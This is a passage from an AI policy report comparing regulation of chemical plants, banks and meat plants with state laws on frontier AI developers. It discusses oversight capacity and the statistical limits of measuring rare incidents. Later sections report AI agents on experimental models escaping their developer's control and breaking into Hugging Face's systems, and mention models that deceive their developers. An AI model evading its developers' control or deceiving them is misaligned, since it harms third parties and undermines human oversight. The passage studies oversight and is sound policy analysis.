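Even with thousands of plants, researchers often disagree. Bui and Kapon describe the 33/50 program, in which the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half. Two of the studies they cite found a significant effect and two did not. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a paper on EPA rules for toxic air pollution, notes that earlier reviews of federal rules ran into the same two obstacles: missing plant-level data and the difficulty of working out what would have happened without the rule.

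### Accidents under the Risk Management Program

The federal Risk Management Program deals with accidents rather than the everyday pollution that planning mandates for toxic chemicals cover, so it is a closer parallel to laws about catastrophic AI risk. Working with the EPA, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) analysed the program's first ten years of accident data in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*.

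Researchers followed 10,446 plants that filed plans in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Each filing lists five years of accidents, so the two filings roughly cover the five years before plants had to comply and the five years after. Reportable accidents fell 22%, from 1,139 to 894. In both periods, the average plant had about 0.02 accidents per year, or one every fifty years.

Almost all of the decline was in accidents that injured workers or contractors, which fell from 761 to 540. Accidents that caused harm outside the site, which the program was mainly meant to prevent, fell from 325 to 305, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

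Kleindorfer and colleagues concluded that changes in what managers reported might explain some or all of the decline. A manager has some discretion over whether a minor injury counts as reportable, but cannot easily leave out an accident that forced the neighbours to evacuate. If plants had become safer in general, both kinds of accident should have become less common.

The study had no comparison group, because the rule covered every plant in its data. By the second filing, the plants were holding larger stocks of dangerous chemicals and the industry was producing more, so a flat accident record might still mean that safety had improved. The study also left out plants that had stopped filing. Some of those had switched to safer chemicals, which would be a benefit of the rule that a study of continuing plants cannot detect.

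Rare disasters are hard to measure even with data from more than ten thousand plants, because one accident can account for nearly all of an apparent change. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City injured 170 people. With that explosion included, the average number of people hurt in each accident that injured workers rose from 2.09 to 2.43 between the two filings. Without it, the average rose only to 2.12.

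### What the plant studies needed and the AI laws lack

Bennear and Bui needed many plants, an untreated group to compare them with, and an outcome that plants reported often. The AI laws cover too few developers for a similar study, and they provide neither an adequate comparison group nor an outcome that is reported often enough.

With only five to fifteen large developers, one unusual company can determine the average. Bennear could adjust for a plant's industry, owner and location because many other plants resembled it in each respect. An analyst adjusting for a developer's size, product, country and attitude to safety would soon have more characteristics than companies. Counting models instead of companies would add few independent cases.

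State AI laws leave researchers without an untreated comparison group. Each factory is in one state, so researchers can compare factories in states that have a planning law with factories in states that don't. But an AI developer sells the same model in all fifty states. If OpenAI writes a framework to comply with California's law, the same company operates in Texas, so Texas can't provide a comparison. California, New York and Illinois brought in their laws at different dates, which would help if each state had its own developers, but largely the same companies fall under all three.

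The other possible comparisons are also poor. Smaller frontier developers have no duty to publish a framework, but there may be only one or two of them, and they differ from Google in many ways besides their legal duties. Developers in other countries face other laws and often use less computing power. Comparing the same companies before and after the law is also unreliable, because several had already published voluntary frameworks and were preparing for European rules at the same time.

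The Toxics Release Inventory gives researchers a frequent, measurable outcome, with a figure for every plant and chemical each year. Critical safety incidents under the AI acts are likely to be rare, since most kinds require actual harm. The public will see only anonymised summaries, so outside researchers won't be able to follow one company's record over time as Bennear followed a plant's.

The AI laws also lack a baseline. Kleindorfer and colleagues took theirs from the accident histories in the plants' first filings. SB 53 requires no such history, so California's official record of incidents begins on the day the law took effect. New York's new office could require developers to disclose earlier incidents, but it would have to rely on records that companies had kept voluntarily.

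### How long a statistical test would take

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose each developer or plant averages one serious incident every ten years, and a new law halves that rate. An analyst counts incidents over equal periods before and after the law. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the change (the test's power) at the 5% significance level, meaning that a law with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in twenty.

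The number of incidents she should expect in the "before" period is approximately

E = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2 × (1 − √R)²]

where R is the new rate divided by the old one, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. The formula uses the fact that the square root of a random count varies by about the same amount whether the average count is large or small. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a slightly rounded version, 4 / (√R − 1)².

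For a law that halves the rate, R is 0.5 and its square root is 0.707. The formula becomes 7.84 / (2 × 0.293²), or about 46 incidents. Eight developers with 0.1 incidents a year each have 0.8 a year in total, so the "before" period has to last about 57 years. Twelve thousand plants at the same rate have 1,200 a year and reach 46 in two weeks. The table also covers two other group sizes and a law that cuts the rate by a fifth, for which the formula gives about 352 incidents.

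| Units covered | Incidents a year before the law | "Before" period needed to detect a halving | "Before" period needed to detect a cut of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 developers | 0.8 | 57 years | 440 years |
| 15 developers | 1.5 | 30 years | 235 years |
| 450 plants | 45 | 1 year | 8 years |
| 12,000 plants | 1,200 | 2 weeks | 3.5 months |

The analyst then needs an "after" period of the same length, so a study of eight developers would take about 114 years. In practice nobody would judge a plant law after a month, because plants need time to change their equipment. But a regulator with 12,000 plants can choose a study length that suits the law, while one with eight developers has to wait for enough incidents.

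The invented rate is the same for both groups, so it favours neither. Real plants had only about 0.02 reportable accidents a year, and at that rate the wait for 12,000 of them would be a little over two months. Nobody knows the rate for AI developers. The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same for 57 years, which is unlikely when the models change every few months. The wait would be longer still if incidents clustered in a few accident-prone firms, as they did among the chemical plants.

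Two years without a serious incident at any of eight developers would not show that the law worked either. That would be only sixteen company-years of data. By a rule of thumb that Columbia University gives, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 16, or 0.19 incidents per company per year, almost double the rate assumed above. At the assumed rate, there would be a one-in-five chance of two such years even if the law did nothing.

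The National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* warns regulators that incident data seldom reveal changes in the risk of rare disasters. A long quiet period can persuade a regulator that its rules are working when they are not, and a single disaster can discredit rules that had reduced the risk. In a speech a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed eleven workers in April 2010, President Obama said that new technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer.

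### What the plant results predict for AI developers

Even if no one ever measures the AI laws' effect, the plant studies help a little in predicting it. They make it more believable that requiring a firm to plan can change what it does, even when the law sets no limits. But they give almost no basis for estimating how large the change would be at an AI developer.

The 30% is an average across thousands of different plants. Stavins and Miller explain that, under a planning law, plants that can cut pollution cheaply tend to do so, while plants with high costs make plans but change little. The average therefore depends on the mix of plants. Nobody knows which kind of plant OpenAI or Meta would resemble, and there are too few developers for unusual responses to average out.

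Factories also had a financial reason to act that AI developers may lack. A factory that uses less solvent spends less on it, so a plan can pay for itself. Some AI safety work has commercial value too, since customers don't want a model that leaks their data. But a developer that delays a release to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon loses sales and saves nothing on supplies. Stavins and Miller's theoretical model implies that planning laws work best where planning effort strongly reduces risk. That link is fairly well established for factories, but researchers are still trying to find out whether it holds for frontier models.

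Many of the plants had probably never traced a toxic chemical through their production line before planning laws required it, so the first plan could turn up easy savings. The largest AI developers already had teams working on catastrophic risk and had published safety policies before SB 53, so the law may change less at those companies than at a newcomer that has never written a safety policy.

Besides the 31,000 plants, the researchers on Stavins and Miller's project studied chlorine manufacturers from 1976 to 2001. Having to report releases publicly did not make these plants any more likely to adopt a cleaner technology. Other regulation did make the industry cleaner, mostly by reducing demand for chlorine so that older plants closed. This does not contradict Bennear, because public reporting is a weaker duty than planning. But predicting the chlorine industry's response from the average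 for all manufacturers would have given the wrong answer.

The accident data are closer in subject to the AI laws and should lower expectations further. Kleindorfer and colleagues found no significant fall in accidents that harmed people or property off site, and they judged the government's early estimates of the program's benefits to be very optimistic.

### What researchers can learn from a few companies

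For the foreseeable future, researchers cannot measure the AI laws' effect on the number of catastrophes. Even if the number of large developers grew to 36 by 2030, the illustration above would still require nearly thirteen years of records on each side of the law, and no official record exists for the years before it. The laws' effect on what companies write, decide and report is easier to study, and having few companies helps in some ways.

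Political scientists use process tracing to work out why a particular event happened. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in March but holds it back until June. An investigator lists the possible causes and asks what evidence each would have left. If the law caused the delay, there should be messages from before the decision in which engineers or lawyers warn that the model has crossed a threshold in the framework and that releasing it would risk a penalty. If a chip shortage caused it, the company's capacity plans should show the shortage, and the safety discussion may have come after the decision.

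With good records, researchers could establish with some confidence that the law changed that decision. They can't do this with a statistical study of thousands of plants, because they can't tell from Bennear's 30% which plants would have cleaned up anyway. But tracing one decision doesn't show how often the law has such an effect. Investigators also tend to hear about dramatic cases, and a company that never considered delaying a release leaves no record of a decision to trace. Most of the evidence is inside the company, so researchers would depend on voluntary access, lawsuits or employees who come forward.

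**Comparing frameworks before and after the law.** SB 53 lists ten topics for a framework, and a researcher can check which of them each company's older, voluntary policy covered and how specifically. If three developers had written nothing about the risks of using their own models internally and all three added a section just before January 2026, the law is a likely cause. The law could also weaken commitments, because a company that can now be fined for breaking its own promises may replace "we will" with "we may".

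Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now keep a voluntary policy beside the legally required one, so the two documents can also be compared. Any commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy is one the company was willing to make but not to have the Attorney General enforce. However, European deadlines fell in the same period, so a new section may be due more to EU rules than to California law. A better document also does not prove safer conduct, just as a plant's plan did not prove lower releases.

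A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a thief reaching a server that holds model weights but failing to copy them. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so an analyst who counts them can gather enough data sooner. If eight developers each recorded ten a year, the analyst could detect a halving with about seven months of data from before the law and seven months from after it. The National Academies Press' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the report on high-hazard industries, suggests that regulators work with companies to collect such data. It cautions that near misses may not track the risk of a major disaster closely enough to serve as a legal standard.

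The current AI laws require reports of few near misses. They would not cover the attempted theft, but they cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt. New York's office could expand the list of reportable incidents by rule.

Any such count would run into the problem Bui found with filing fees, because a company that improves its monitoring will find and report more incidents. Kleindorfer and colleagues' method would partly solve this. They compared accidents that managers could choose to leave out with accidents that outsiders would notice. With AI, if companies' own reports of deceptive models doubled while leaks of model weights that outsiders could confirm stayed level, better detection would be a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in safety. The researchers also read the descriptions of 85 accidents for which plants had listed no consequences,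 and judged that plants should have listed some for 3 of them and that 24 were unclear. A state that receives a handful of AI reports a year could read all of them this closely.

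## Whether self-written plans make sense when there are only a few firms

A state could write separate safety conditions for each of the five to fifteen large frontier developers, which no agency could do for 11,740 plants. This removes one of the main reasons for letting firms write their own plans, but two others remain. Nobody can easily measure whether a developer is safe, and developers know far more about their models than any official does. These are good reasons to make developers analyse their own risks, but not to let them make the final decision about how to handle those risks.

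### The argument for self-written plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out the conditions under which a government should prefer this approach to a rule about equipment or results. If information and enforcement cost nothing, they argue, the choice would not matter, because an agency could write an endlessly detailed equipment rule and adjust it whenever technology changed. Real agencies have limited money, so they should choose the kind of rule that costs least to get right. The case for self-written plans has three premises:

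- **Firms differ too much for one technical rule.** They may use different processes from one another, or their technology may change so quickly that no rule fits for long.
- **Results cost too much to measure.** A limit on results works only if the agency can measure them, or something closely tied to them.
- **Firms know more than the regulator.** They can work out more cheaply how their own operations might cause harm and how to prevent it.

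Food processing satisfies all three conditions. Coglianese and Lazer quote federal food regulators who found that no two juice makers used the same ingredients, technique and building, even for similar products. Contamination is invisible, and laboratory tests for it may take longer than a perishable product keeps. The people who run the production line also know best where it goes wrong.

Coglianese and Lazer treat a large number of regulated sites as itself a sign that the sites differ greatly. They also expect the number of sites to affect whether an agency has the resources to approve plans before firms use them.

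### Differences between ten firms

Suppose an agency needs 500 hours of staff time to study one firm and write conditions that suit it. Ten AI developers would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. The plants in the Risk Management Program would take almost 5.9 million hours, or about 3,450 people working for a year. The 500 hours is an invented figure, but even if the real one were ten times higher, thirty people could cover all ten developers in a year.

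Separate conditions could also reflect how well each firm behaves. Coglianese and Nash describe research on pulp and paper mills in four countries that sorted firms by management style, from "true believers" who went beyond the law to laggards who resisted even their basic duties. An agency that oversees ten developers could demand more of a laggard, whereas one that oversees thousands of mills has to write much the same rule for all of them.

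However, the first premise also concerns change over time, and having only a few firms does not slow that change. A condition that names a particular test or filter may suit the models a developer has in January but not the ones it releases in June. The state could instead require the developer to keep looking for new risks and respond to them. That condition would remain suitable for longer, but it would also be a form of management-based regulation.

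In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend a management-based approach to AI largely on these grounds. They compare fixed rules to roadside barriers, which work only if the regulator knows where the road goes. They compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which allows movement but needs a person to hold it. Their concern is the variety of models and uses, not the number of companies. One model can write software, summarise research and give advice, and small changes in training can greatly alter its behaviour. They cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that lists more than 1,000 AI risks.

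Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger for AI in general than for the state AI laws. Their examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, social media feeds that showed a teenager material about suicide, and biased hiring software. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover one class of model and a short list of catastrophes, so officials would not have to anticipate every use. Coglianese and Crum also accept fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as making a chatbot mention a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm. By the same reasoning, a state could set minimum security standards for storing model weights and leave less familiar risks to the developers' own plans.

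### Measuring safety and knowing the models

Having fewer firms does not make safety easier to measure. Officials can test a model before its release, but the tests reveal only the dangers that someone thought to look for. Counting disasters does not help either, because with eight developers it could take decades to detect even a large improvement in safety.

Regulators sometimes avoid this problem by measuring an input. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, which an agency can calculate from the fuel a plant burns without measuring it in the chimney. This works because a tonne of a given fuel releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide. Computing power is the obvious input to measure for AI because developers can count it, but the same amount can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

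Having only a few firms should narrow the gap between what regulators and developers know, at least at first. An official who follows one developer full time can get to know its models, its managers and its past mistakes. But the developer sees each new model first, employs the people who built it and may change it before the official has finished studying the previous model. If AI systems take over more of the research, the gap could widen.

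Firms also have reasons to withhold what they know. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors would probably miss and that would be expensive to fix. A firm may therefore be most tempted to leave out the hazards for which the government most needs its expertise.

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, whose work HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* summarises, argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody, including the firm, can foresee. She prefers rules for particular uses of AI. This is a serious objection to self-written plans, but it applies equally to conditions written by officials, who can't foresee those harms either. It is a better argument for giving the state a way to act quickly once trouble appears than for rejecting self-written plans.

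### What is left of the case

Developers should still analyse their own risks, because nobody else knows enough to do it well. What they do next depends on their incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer describe with a simple model. A firm will plan voluntarily if E(M), the gain it expects from what the planning turns up, exceeds the cost of planning. Once it knows what the plan involves, it will carry it out voluntarily if M, the actual gain, is above zero.

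In their example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. E(M) is therefore $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan.

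The Massachusetts law works best when M is positive. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of the facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects identified in their planning, although the law did not require them to. For an AI developer, M will often be negative, because delaying a release reduces sales. The model implies that the state must then enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

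SB 53 has penalties for both, but they are small for companies of this size. A developer can also avoid an expensive promise by leaving it out of its framework.

Requiring approval in advance would let officials send back a weak framework. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement by regulators is most useful when the standard for a good plan is unclear and when firms are likely to treat planning as paperwork. Both conditions fit frontier AI. Their main argument against approval is the cost of reading so many plans. They believe this is why American regulators did not approve fish processors' safety plans in advance, while Canada's better-funded agency did. That argument would not apply to a state with only ten frameworks to read.

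Coglianese and Crum, who defend management-based regulation, list approval of a firm's plan among the stronger measures a state could use for riskier AI tools. They warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions". *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI risk management is coming to suit the working habits and technical staff of large companies without reducing harm enough, and it calls for a wider range of experts. If ten companies write all the plans, their employees' view of what counts as a risk will dominate unless someone outside the companies can change the text.

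### Licences, resident inspectors and negotiated agreements

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each power reactor separately. Each licence sets technical limits for that plant, which the operator can't change without the commission's approval. AI licences could similarly require one developer to improve the security of its model weights before training a larger model, and another to test a new research system before using it in-house. New York already requires large developers to register, but registration depends on paperwork and fees, not safety.

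The main drawback of licensing each model is delay. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to get their combined construction and operating licence, and applicants pay for the commission's review hours. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would become more than 500 times bigger over the same period. A state could avoid much of the delay by licensing the company instead, but it would then know less about any particular model when it gave permission.

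Individual conditions also invite complaints of unequal treatment. If one developer must test a model for sixty days and its rival for thirty, the difference could decide who reaches the market first. The state could publish its reasons and apply a common minimum, but it would still have to defend any difference challenged in court.

Federal law requires continuous supervision of meat plants by on-site government inspectors, who once relied mainly on looking at and smelling carcasses. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture also began requiring the plants to write and follow their own food safety plans, and the inspectors had to check that they did.

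Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government audit which found that many inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans. When the department examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Salmonella still fell by 10–60%, depending on the type of meat, so the programme may have done some good.

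The closest parallel for AI is the examiners who work inside the largest banks. Ten developers would need far fewer inspectors than thousands of meat plants, but each inspector would have to understand frontier models, and the state would be competing with the companies it inspects to hire such people. An inspector who only checks that staff follow the framework would run into the same problem as the meat inspectors.

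In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business under a negotiated agreement. Under the agreement, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent keeps the power to halt the release of a model. A legislature would be unlikely to write such a specific rule for a whole industry.

The agreement also shows the drawbacks of bargaining. The public saw the terms only after the parties had settled them. The officials had leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI, so they could not demand the same of Google or Meta. The agreement also did not settle how OpenAI should manage its tests. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor experimental models. The state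 says the models escaped the company's control and broke into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of a model or a model gained access to outside networks.

### New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0

The escape has influenced lawmakers in both states. In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion developing their models over three years. Unlike the current revenue test, this spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no product on sale.

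These companies would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated and whether they were using models to speed up work on later ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. The original act's incident reports mostly follow actual harm, so the new reports would give the state much earlier warning.

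State-licensed examiners would also assess each company's safety practices and its own account of its risks. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or the companies will "run circles around them". He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had limited information and only a few days.

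Licensed examiners would narrow the knowledge gap without requiring the state to employ all the experts. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors have an incentive to go easy on the firms that pay them, so the state must check the auditors as well as the firms. Illinois already requires a yearly audit, and *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom has signed bills on independent audits.

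The bill departs furthest from self-written plans by letting a state office, DIGIT, limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a dangerous activity or restrict a model's use in New York. The state could therefore intervene regardless of what a developer's framework contained.

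Gounardes argues that recent incidents show the public "can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves". Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Governor Hochul has also suggested New York might require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Judging by that headline, the state had barely begun to staff its oversight office in September 2026. An office with so few people would struggle to decide when a computing limit was necessary, or to defend its decision against a company with far more experts.

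### California's "speed limits"

On 7 December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls its restrictions "speed limits". The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

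Focal News reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power a company could devote to self-improvement. A company would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power between safety work and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

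SB 53 lets each developer decide how thoroughly to review a model before using it extensively in-house. The waiting period would replace part of that discretion with a minimum set by the state, giving staff time to find problems before a flawed model helps build the next one. The quarterly reviews address the common objection that fixed rules go out of date.

The cap on computing is harder to get right. Suppose a company has a million chips and may use 20% of them, or 200,000, for self-improvement. If it buys another million, it can use 400,000, so its research could speed up unless the state lowered the percentage. The company's own engineers would also be the first to classify the work. When a model fixes a fault in training software, one company might count that as self-improvement and another as routine maintenance. The evaluators would need enough access to challenge such decisions,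 and Becker said the cost of the evaluations was still undecided.

Bonta said California had a particular responsibility to act because the industry is based there, and that he did not expect Congress to pass such a law. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a similar bill in Congress, which would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

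Critics of prescriptive AI rules had argued generally against such limits before California's bill appeared. Coglianese and Crum argue that rigid limits can deny society useful inventions and that regulators seldom know enough to set them at the right level. A cap could also slow safety research if it depends on the same automated tools. These objections are weaker against a limit that officials revise every three months for five companies than against a permanent rule for a whole industry. But officials would have to base their revisions on the companies' own figures, so the quality of the limit would depend on how well evaluators checked them.

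## How much attention a regulator can give each firm

One full-time official overseeing ten AI developers can spend about 170 hours a year on each, compared with perhaps three hours for a plant under the Risk Management Program. But neither California nor New York has given its AI office the power to inspect a developer or test its models. California's largest fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales. The bank regulators who rejected five large banks' plans in 2016 had examiners inside the banks, a legal standard for judging the plans and the power to restrict a bank's growth.

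Scrutiny per firm is the skilled regulatory attention that one firm receives in a year. It depends on how many staff the regulator has for each firm, what the law lets them see and test, how well they understand it, and whether the firm has reason to fear sanctions. Having fewer firms raises the number of staff per firm, but it doesn't give those staff more legal powers or skill, or make sanctions stronger. An official with plenty of time but no right of entry still learns mainly what the firm chooses to disclose.

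### Inspectors for plants and officials for developers

In the early 2010s the EPA wanted its regional offices to inspect about 4% of the plants in the Risk Management Program each year. With 11,740 plants, that is about 470 inspections a year, so the average time between inspections of a plant would be 25 years. A plant must renew its plan at least every five years, so it would file about five plans between inspections. If the EPA did only 250 inspections a year, the average time between them would be 47 years for each plant.

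Inspectors visit some plants more often than others, so few plants have the average wait between visits. Suppose inspectors make 200 of their 470 visits a year to the 1,000 most dangerous plants. They would visit each of those plants every five years and each of the other 10,740 about every 40 years.

If an inspection takes 80 hours, including travel and the report, a plant inspected every 25 years gets an average of 3.2 hours of attention a year. An official who works 1,700 hours a year and covers ten developers can give each of them 170 hours, about fifty times as much. The 80 hours is an assumption, but each developer would still get more attention than each plant under any plausible figure.

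New York had close to just that one official in September 2026, when Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DIGIT, the office that will administer the RAISE Act. Spangler identifies the new deputy director as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. In November, a week after DIGIT opened its registration portal, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement team, the ASSET Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and was still hiring the rest of the team.

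California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, estimated in 2025 that it would need eight positions and $2 million a year for its work under an earlier version of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the positions would include lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and that the department could not do the work without extra money. The earlier version would also have sent the department incident reports and summaries of audits. The final act gave the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what the state needs now.

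Eight people for ten developers would still be a high ratio by the standards of plant regulation. To match that ratio, the EPA would need almost 9,400 people for the Risk Management Program alone. For comparison, the whole California Department of Justice was due to have 6,093 positions in 2026–27, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

The Office of Emergency Services has 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), but most of them deal with disaster grants, emergency response and public-safety communications. At least one employee, Michael Chen, knows the subject well. He helped write Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* before joining the office.

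Serious enforcement against one company can fully occupy a team of this size. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that the state's investigation of OpenAI's restructuring lasted a year and a half. California's November 2026 complaint against the same company lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. If a second developer had a similar accident in the same month, the state would have to find another team or delay one of the cases.

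The skills of the staff matter as much as their number. Gilman and Phillips have the background to write rules and bring cases. A state also needs people who have designed tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, so that it can judge whether a developer tested for this properly.

### What officials can demand to see

DIGIT will receive developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the New York State Senate's text lets it require more information by rule, such as a company's account of what happened after an incident. But the act does not let DIGIT's staff enter a developer's offices, run their own tests on a model or reject a framework. The Department of Financial Services, DIGIT's parent agency, sends examiners into banks, but its authority to do so comes from banking law.

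California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to enter, test or reject either. The Attorney General can do more. Older laws let him issue subpoenas during an investigation and, after he sues, use court procedures to obtain documents and question witnesses under oath.

Bonta has used these powers against OpenAI. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. An examiner with access to OpenAI's monitoring records might have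 noticed the earlier signs, but an official reading a quarterly summary probably would not have.

The state opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. OpenAI then acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, so the subpoena gave the state information that was not public. The complaint still accuses OpenAI of obstruction, alleging that it otherwise supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

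OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the state and published technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

SB 53 would have required developers to report few of these incidents to the state. Shortly before passing the act, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An agent that breaks into another company's system without injuring anyone may fall outside the definition, unless it also deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

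Analysts disagree about how much checking SB 53 allows. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a critique from an advocacy group, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI's view is closer to the text of the act, under which the state can verify claims when someone brings it evidence but which doesn't provide for routine checks. California's subpoena power against OpenAI does not come from SB 53.

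### How regulators rejected five banks' plans

Eight American banks are so large and so closely tied to other financial firms that the failure of one could spread around the world. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires each to write a resolution plan, usually called a living will, explaining how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without a public rescue or a wider panic. Like a frontier AI framework, the plan is the firm's own analysis of how things could go wrong and what it would do in response.

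Unlike California or New York, the bank regulators can reject the plan. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review it together. If both find that it is not credible or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the bank what is wrong and set a deadline for fixing it. If the bank fails to fix the plan, they can raise its capital requirements or limit its growth and activities. If it still has not fixed the plan after two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

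The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012, and some ran to tens of thousands of pages. In August 2014 the FDIC judged the plans of eleven large banks not credible. The Federal Reserve didn't join that finding, so the agencies could not impose the legal penalties. They instead told the banks to make improvements by July 2015, including simpler corporate structures and arrangements to keep shared services such as computer systems running during a bankruptcy.

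In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced the results for the eight banks. Their staff had compared all the banks' plans one topic at a time, including capital and cash. The agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan, for example, lacked good enough models for estimating how much cash its main subsidiaries would need in a failure. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Citigroup's was the only plan that neither agency rejected, though it also had shortcomings.

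Four of the five banks corrected their plans by the October deadline. Wells Fargo did not, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. The agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after Wells Fargo submitted a better plan.

The agencies could compare the plans this closely because there were only eight, but they also needed people who knew the banks. Examiners work inside the largest banks all year and have a legal right to see their records. In 2012, JPMorgan had about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, according to press reports at the time. Supervising ten AI developers at the same staffing level would take about 1,100 officials.

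Even with 110 people, regulators can look in the wrong place. They had not stationed anyone in JPMorgan's chief investment office, which lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades that year.

Critics of living wills say that regulators took too long and that nobody knows whether the plans would work. The first joint rejections came almost six years after Congress passed the law, and none of the eight banks has had to use its plan. Experience with other banks is discouraging. Silicon Valley Bank, a smaller bank under a separate FDIC planning rule, filed its first plan in December 2022 and failed in March 2023. The government protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading. That same March, Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse instead of carrying out the resolution plan they had spent years preparing, because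 they feared using it would cause a wider crisis.

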